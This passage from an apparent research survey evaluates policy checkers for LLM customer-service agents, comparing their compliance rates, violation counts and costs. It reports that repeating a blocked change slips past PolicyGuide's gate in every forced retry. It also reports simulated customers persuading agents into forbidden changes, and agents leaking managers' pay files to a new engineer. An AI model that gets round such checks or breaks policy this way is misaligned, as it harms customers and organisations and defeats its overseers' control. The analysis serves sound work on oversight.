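To measure how often agents followed the telecom procedure, two of the researchers separately worked out the required steps and their order, then agreed on a common set of rules. The rules covered identification, diagnosis before treatment, consent, the order of repairs and a final check. A run was process-valid if it passed the benchmark and met every rule that applied. This measure is close to safe success, but a repair in the wrong order counts as much as missing consent.

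The table divides 160 telecom runs per design, four on each of 40 tasks.

| Design | Process-valid success | Success with a broken rule | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 28 (17.5%) | 51 | 81 |
| PolicyGuard | 21 (13.1%) | 67 | 72 |
| Flowchart in the agent's prompt | 63 (39.4%) | 15 | 82 |
| Verifier with policy text | 68 (42.5%) | 36 | 56 |
| PolicyGuide | 90 (56.2%) | 52 | 18 |

PolicyGuide more than tripled the number of successes that followed the procedure, by completing tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed. The number of successes with a broken rule barely changed, at 52 with PolicyGuide and 51 without it. PolicyGuard increased total successes by nine but reduced those that followed the procedure by seven.

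The agent with the flowchart in its prompt had the fewest unsafe successes, but it failed half of its runs. A company might prefer this agent if a violation does much more harm than an unfinished call, and PolicyGuide if failures do serious harm. Choosing between them requires both the success rate and the violation rate.

An agent can also easily get past PolicyGuide's gate by repeating a blocked change. The gate blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, gives advice, and then stops checking until the customer writes again. When Kang and colleagues forced an agent to repeat a blocked change at 13 saved points, all 13 retries went through. In ordinary airline tests, PolicyGuide consistently refused 22 of 24 forbidden requests, compared with all 24 for PolicyGuard.

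PolicyGuide did slightly better than PolicyGuard when a simulated customer tried to talk the agent into a forbidden change. These customers succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20% without a checker. The figures come from only 20 tasks with four attempts each.

### Two ways to classify the same tasks

The PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide papers report the same overall telecom scores for the agent without a checker and for PolicyGuard, but divide the 114 tasks differently. The PolicyGuard paper classifies 88 as requests to refuse and 26 as changes to make, while the PolicyGuide paper classifies 43 as refusals and 71 as changes.

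Whether the agent appears better at refusals or at changes depends on how the tasks are divided. Under the first division, GPT 5.4 without a checker consistently completes 9% of refusals and 54% of changes. Under the second, it completes 44% of refusals and 4% of changes. The first paper reports that telecom changes stayed at 14 tasks with PolicyGuard. Under the second division, they fell from three to two.

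The overall telecom gain from PolicyGuide doesn't depend on either division, but claims about whether a checker helps telecom agents refuse or act do. Those claims aren't safe to rely on until the researchers explain why the divisions differ. The two papers also come from the same team and use the same benchmark, so they aren't fully independent confirmations.

### Rules written as code

ToolGuard's poor results don't rule out deterministic checkers, which always return the same verdict for the same facts. In an early example, *Reason Less, Verify More* added four hand-written gates to a GPT-4o-mini airline agent. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, so blocking forbidden actions also helped it complete tasks.

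Writing every rule by hand is slow, but a model can write rules that make no sense. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) asked a model to extract rules from τ²-bench's policies. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that the agent needed to authenticate anyone. It also required confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status.

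NOMOS uses ordinary code to compare each candidate rule with the tool definitions, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It ended up with 10 airline rules from 79 candidates and five retail rules from 53. The researchers also replayed old conversations to find rules that would have blocked successful work. During development, one rule refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that passed.

With a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent, the share of airline changes that broke an encoded rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Violating calls fell from 234 to 3, while compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. In retail, violating calls fell from 188 to 40, and compliant calls rose from 423 to 542. Airline reliability also improved significantly, as measured by pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4.

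These results are better than ToolGuard's, perhaps because NOMOS deployed fewer rules and could use facts from the customer's messages. The agent was also weaker and broke many more rules to begin with. The airline baseline depends partly on a strict reading of the confirmation rule, and a looser reading lowers it from 66.3% to 36.8%. The measure also covers only the clauses the researchers encoded, so it can't detect violations of the rest of the policy.

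Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) showed that gap in *LEANGUARD*. They wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the checker applies them correctly. They then tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

| τ²-bench, average of five models | No checker | Block only | Block with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (%) | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
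| Episodes a model judge flagged for a violation (%) | 9.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

Without the checker, agents executed at least 33 changes that the Lean rules forbade. With it, they executed none, as the proof guarantees when the data are accurate. But the judge, which considered the whole policy, still flagged 6.5% of episodes when the checker explained its blocks. The judge was one of the tested models and could be wrong, so its figures are approximate. They still suggest that a checker with a proved guarantee can miss a fair number of violations of rules that nobody formalised.

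The explanation told the agent which rule it had broken and how to fix the violation. Adding it recovered some of the lost task success, and the remaining drop of 1.8 points wasn't significant. In a separate test of attack resistance, the same approach cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agent no permission to change anything in that test, so it couldn't complete legitimate tasks that required a change.

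Model-based checkers cover more of the policy, but their mistakes are harder to predict. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that some guard models blocked few compliant requests but missed many violations, while another blocked many compliant requests and still didn't catch the most violations. Even a guard model trained for the task missed about 8% of the violations in its tests.

For the airline, this suggests using code to check fare classes, flown flights and payment limits, and a model to judge whether the customer has agreed. PolicyGuard's checklist shows the risk of letting a model write the code unsupervised. When Kang and colleagues compared the checklist with the policy, they found that it gave some customers three free bags instead of four and omitted the rule against changing cabins after the customer has flown part of the trip. PolicyGuard's verifier could still consult the original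 policy, but a code guard built from the same checklist would have enforced the wrong allowance every time.

### Violations outside the conversation

Even a checker that reads every message correctly can't detect some violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet" containing pay information that only managers and human resources staff may see. Nothing in the agent's context shows this, and the agent shares all three files.

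Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a set of 60 such cases and 60 similar but safe requests. They tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had people review every run. The agents committed a violation in 286 of 300 runs on the risky cases (95.3%). The agents had instructions to be proactive and "just get things done", which probably raised the figure.

Adding general policy rules to the prompt cut violations to 122 of 300, or 40.7%, although the agents still couldn't see which files or people the rules applied to. Violation rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The agents may simply have become more cautious. On the safe requests, Wu and Gong counted violations but not refusals, so their results don't show how much legitimate work any added caution prevented.

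A second model reading the same conversation would lack the same facts. The researchers therefore built Sentinel, a deterministic checker with access to the organisation's records. Before an agent shares a file, Sentinel determines who would receive which information and compares that with each file's permitted audience. It also records what the agent has read, so it can block the agent from sending an outsider an email that combines a public document with a confidential one.

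This also helps with violations that build up over several permitted steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the policy. For example, if an airline agent may refund up to $100 without approval, three $50 refunds would each pass a check on the amount, so the checker has to keep a running total.

Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 violations across the risky and safe cases, and wrongly stopped or questioned only five safe runs. A filter that looked for sensitive words and figures in visible text caught about 40% of violations. But Wu and Gong designed Sentinel and the test cases together, gave Sentinel complete records, and applied it to runs that had already finished. They didn't test whether a blocked agent would then share the two permitted files and leave out the third.

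Real records are also incomplete. Wu and Gong tested this by randomly deleting people and documents from Sentinel's database. Sentinel caught 80% of the designed violations on average with 80% of the entries left, and 52% with half left. When they removed only the labels specifying how widely each person or document may share information, detection fell to 40%.

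## What checking costs in money and time

When the airline's verifier reviews a flight change, the airline pays for another model call and the customer waits for the verdict. If the verifier blocks the change, the agent has to ask another question or try again, which costs more and takes longer. A check is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the added expense and delay.

### Where the costs come from

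The price of a check depends on how much text the verifier reads and writes. To judge whether a customer has agreed to a change, it has to read the conversation from the beginning every time. Checks therefore get more expensive as a conversation grows, just as an agent's own steps do.

*The Verifier Tax*, by Sah and colleagues, compares a single agent with two designs that each add a planner and a verifier. These designs made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the single agent and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Tokens rose more than calls because the planner's and verifier's messages lengthened the text that later calls had to process. The planner accounts for some of the increase, so a verifier alone should add fewer calls and tokens.

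On airline tasks, GLM-4-9B's median Triad run used 81,000 tokens, but 5% of runs used at least 355,000. Long conversations are probably the main cause, since 5% of the single agent's runs were also very long, at 129,000 tokens or more. Sah and colleagues attribute the longest Triad runs to long block-and-revise loops, but this is doubtful because, by their own counts, the verifier rejected only one proposal in a row more than 95% of the time.

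Blocking an agent's action can be expensive even if the check itself is free. ToolGuard checks actions with ordinary code, yet it raised the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 airline conversations from $47.07 to $58.76. PolicyGuard raised it only to $50.26, even though each of its checks requires a paid model call. Kang and colleagues found that on tasks requiring a change, ToolGuard added an average of 3.9 messages between agent and customer, while PolicyGuard, which identifies the missing step, added 1.7.

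The delay depends on whether the checks run in series or in parallel with the agent's work. Suppose the agent needs three seconds to write its next message and the verifier needs eight to reach a verdict. In series, the customer waits 11 seconds. In parallel, the customer waits eight, but the agent starts work before the verifier has finished checking whether it should.

### Measured costs

The table compares each agent with and without a checker. Costs and times are averages per conversation. Triad's figures are in tokens because its models ran on the researchers' own servers.

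| Design and agent | Model checks | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triad, GPT-OSS-20B, airline | – | 32,500 → 86,300 tokens | – |
| Triad, GLM-4-9B, airline | – | 58,300 → 130,200 tokens | – |
| PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4 | 1.3 | 5.4 → 6.5 cents | 32 → 45 |
| PolicyGuard, GPT 5.4, smaller verifier | 1.1 | 5.4 → about 5.7 cents | 32 → 33 |
| PolicyGuard, Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 23.5 → 25.1 cents | 39 → 58 |
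| PolicyGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.6 | 9.2 → 9.9 cents | 68 → 112 |
| ToolGuard, GPT 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 → 5.8 cents | – |
| ToolGuard, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 23.5 → 29.4 cents | – |
| PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4, airline | 7.6 | 5.4 → about 46 cents | 36 → 210 |
| PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4, telecom | 11.5 | adds 56 cents | 46 → 248 |
| NOMOS code rules, airline | 0 | – | 20 → 21 |
| PolicyGuard-style verifier, same test as NOMOS | 1.4 | – | 20 → 37 |

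With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard raised the bill for 200 conversations from $10.83 to $13.08, an increase of about one cent per conversation. It added 13 seconds on average, mostly on tasks that required a change. If the whole delay fell on those tasks, each would take about 25 seconds longer. Yu and colleagues built their own version of the verifier and found a similar average delay, but the 95th percentile for its runs was 2.8 times that of their code rules.

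PolicyGuide is far more expensive. Its verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation in airline tasks, $0.34 in retail and $0.56 in telecom, and these figures from Kang and colleagues exclude the agent's own fees. The same agent cost about five cents per conversation on the same airline tasks in the PolicyGuard tests, so PolicyGuide's verifier costs roughly seven times as much as the agent it supervises. The verifier also runs before every reply. Dividing the extra time by the number of checks gives about 23 seconds per check on airline tasks, a long pause in a live chat.

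### Ways to make checks cheaper

The simplest way to save money and time is to check fewer actions. PolicyGuard reviews only calls that change data, so it can't stop an agent from promising a refund that it never issues. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which supervises coding agents, uses a model to check only critical system calls. It made an average of 7.8 checks per task, which added 38% to the cost and 79% to the time. A competing design made 63.7 checks per task, which added 364% to the cost and 356% to the time.

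Code can also approve routine calls so that a model reviews only the unusual ones. In *ToolFence* (2026), calls that match an approved pattern skip the model review. Tasks took 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, 6.3 without it, and 81.7 with CaMeL, a defence that makes repeated model calls to write and run code. The saving depends on how well the approved patterns fit, and a harmful call that matches one gets no further review.

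A smaller verifier is cheaper and faster but makes more mistakes. When Kang and colleagues replaced the GPT 5.4 verifier with GPT 5.4-mini, the median delay per check fell from 7.9 seconds to 2.6. The total bill fell by about 13%, which cut the verifier's added cost from 1.1 cents per conversation to about 0.3. But pass^4 fell from 0.58 to 0.52, and that drop erased half of PolicyGuard's original gain. Most of the loss was on requests the agent should have refused, where the verifier matters most.

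The loss can be larger. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the agent completed 38% of airline tasks in all five runs with a verifier running on a commercial model, but 16% with one running on a local model. Without any check it completed about 20%, so the local verifier may have been worse than none. Training a small model specifically for checking might avoid this. The trained checker in *StepGuard* (2026) takes 0.6 seconds per call and accounts for about 7% of task time, even though it inspects every call.

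Prompt caching, which discounts recently processed text, also lowers fees. PolicyGuide starts every prompt with the same policy, tool descriptions and flowchart, and 86% to 88% of its prompt tokens come from the cache. The airline verifier costs $0.40 per conversation. Without caching it would cost about $0.86, assuming cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Caching doesn't change the verdicts, but it discourages designers from tailoring the policy text to each customer, because any change near the start of the prompt loses the discount.

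Caching also doesn't reduce the price of the verifier's output. PolicyGuide's verifier writes more than 2,000 tokens per check, which make up about 70% of its fees. A shorter report would save money but might make the verdicts worse, because the verifier works through the policy in the report. Repeated verdicts also cost money. The verifier in *ChannelGuard* (2026) judges each worker's output five times and uses 31% to 62% of the system's tokens, depending on the agent's model.

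Rules written as code cost almost nothing to run, and NOMOS's take about three microseconds per decision. Compiling the airline rules took 40 model calls, with no fee on a local model or $1.02 on a commercial one. This is done once for each version of the policy. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the code rules and the commercial verifier didn't differ significantly in task success. But the compiler drew candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy, so some of the policy had no rule. One rule also blocked cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets, although the policy allows them if the flights stay the same.

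Running a check in parallel with the agent saves time but gives less protection. OpenAI warns in its agent software documentation that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a parallel check fails. For checks on incoming requests, OpenAI's developer guide recommends finishing the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. An airline could similarly let its agent search flights while a check runs, but hold any change to a booking until the check finishes.

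### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its cost if

xH > F + yV + D

Here x is the average number of violations that checking prevents per conversation, and H is the harm from one violation. F is the added fees, y is the number of completed tasks lost, V is the value of a completed task, and D is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a check costs one cent per conversation and prevents one violation per 100 conversations. Checking 100 conversations costs $1, so the check pays for itself if a violation costs more than $1, provided the check doesn't stop any tasks from being completed and the delay costs nothing. The table shows how this threshold changes under other assumptions, with customers' time valued at $10 an hour.

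| Change to the assumptions | A violation must cost more than |
|---|---|
| None | $1.00 |
| The check prevents one violation per 1,000 conversations | $10.00 |
| It loses one completion per 100 conversations, worth $5 | $6.00 |
| Customers wait 13 seconds longer | $4.60 |
| It loses that completion and customers wait 13 seconds longer | $9.60 |
| Fees are $0.40, as with PolicyGuide | $40.00 |
| Fees are $0.40 and customers wait 174 seconds longer | $88.30 |

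For a cheap check like PolicyGuard, lost completions and waiting can easily matter more than fees. A company that looks only at its model bill could therefore approve a check that loses money.

A check can also increase the number of completed tasks, which makes y negative. PolicyGuide raised the telecom success rate from 38% to 87%. At $0.56 per conversation, that is about $1.16 in fees for each extra completed task, without counting any violations prevented. PolicyGuide could be worth the money in telecom, although some of the extra successes still broke a rule and customers waited more than three minutes longer. In retail, where it raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, the same calculation gives about $38 per extra completed task.

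In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) propose a similar rule and apply it to a verifier that reads the last few messages of a finished task. The verifier added less than one cent to the cost of each run. On 229 retail runs, it rejected 83 of the 137 wrong results and 16 of the 92 correct ones. In a small airline pilot, it rejected 25 of 41 wrong results and 7 of 17 correct ones.

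Their rule counts a correct result as a success even when the verifier rejects it. On that basis, the retail check pays for itself if accepting a wrong result costs more than about two cents. If each rejected correct result loses $5, the threshold rises to about $1. Their agents were also wrong more often than right. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the same rejection rates would raise the threshold to about $13. The check also can't prevent a wrong refund, because it runs after the agent has acted.

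The rule can also guide individual decisions. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose a planned change has a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfectly accurate check costs $0.01, and declining the change costs $2 because a human has to take over. Checking then costs $0.11 on average, which is the $0.01 fee plus 5% of the $2 handover. Acting without a check costs, on average, 5% of what a mistake would cost, so checking is cheaper if a mistake would cost more than $2.20.

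An agent with an imperfect verifier should sometimes reject an action without checking it. If a mistake would be serious enough, acting would be too risky even after a favourable verdict, so the check couldn't change the decision. Wang and colleagues tested this way of choosing checks on agents acting on possibly outdated memories, and it cut checking costs by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. Neither method approved any action that the study counted as harmful, and the selective method let slightly more actions proceed.

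### A stronger model or a human reviewer

A company could instead use the money it spends on checking to buy a better agent. The table uses the airline results from the PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide papers. PolicyGuide's total assumes that the agent's own fees stayed the same.

| Design | Cost of 200 conversations | Tasks completed in all four runs (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | $10.83 | 23 |
| GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard | $13.08 | 29 |
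| GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuide | about $91 | 31 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $47.07 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with PolicyGuard | $50.26 | 39 |

PolicyGuard is the cheapest improvement, at about $0.38 for each extra task that GPT 5.4 completed consistently. Switching to Sonnet cost about $2.79 per extra task but gained more than twice as many tasks. Sonnet's gain also included permitted changes, which PolicyGuard didn't help GPT 5.4 to make. PolicyGuide looks like poor value on these tasks, since Sonnet alone cost about half as much and did better. Kang and colleagues didn't test a stronger model in telecom, where PolicyGuide helped most.

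Better instructions may be cheaper than either. In Zhang and colleagues' main retail comparison, agents given a plan written in advance for each task succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than agents given the same number of shuffled words from the policy. In a related test, the written plans didn't raise average model fees. But someone had to write a plan for each task, and a company doesn't know in advance exactly what each customer will ask.

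Human review costs much more per decision. Without a checker, GPT 5.4 proposed 153 changes in 200 airline conversations. If a reviewer earning $30 an hour spent one minute on each, the reviews would cost about $0.38 per conversation, nearly as much as PolicyGuide's verifier. If the reviewer prevented one violation per 100 conversations, review would pay for itself only if a violation cost more than $38, not counting the time customers spend waiting.

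Reviewing only the riskiest changes costs less. If one change in ten needed approval, the cost would fall to about four cents per conversation. OpenAI's software can pause an agent before a sensitive tool call until someone approves or rejects it. None of these policy-checking studies tested human reviewers, so it is unclear how many violations reviewers would catch, or how carefully they would still read after approving a hundred correct changes in a row.
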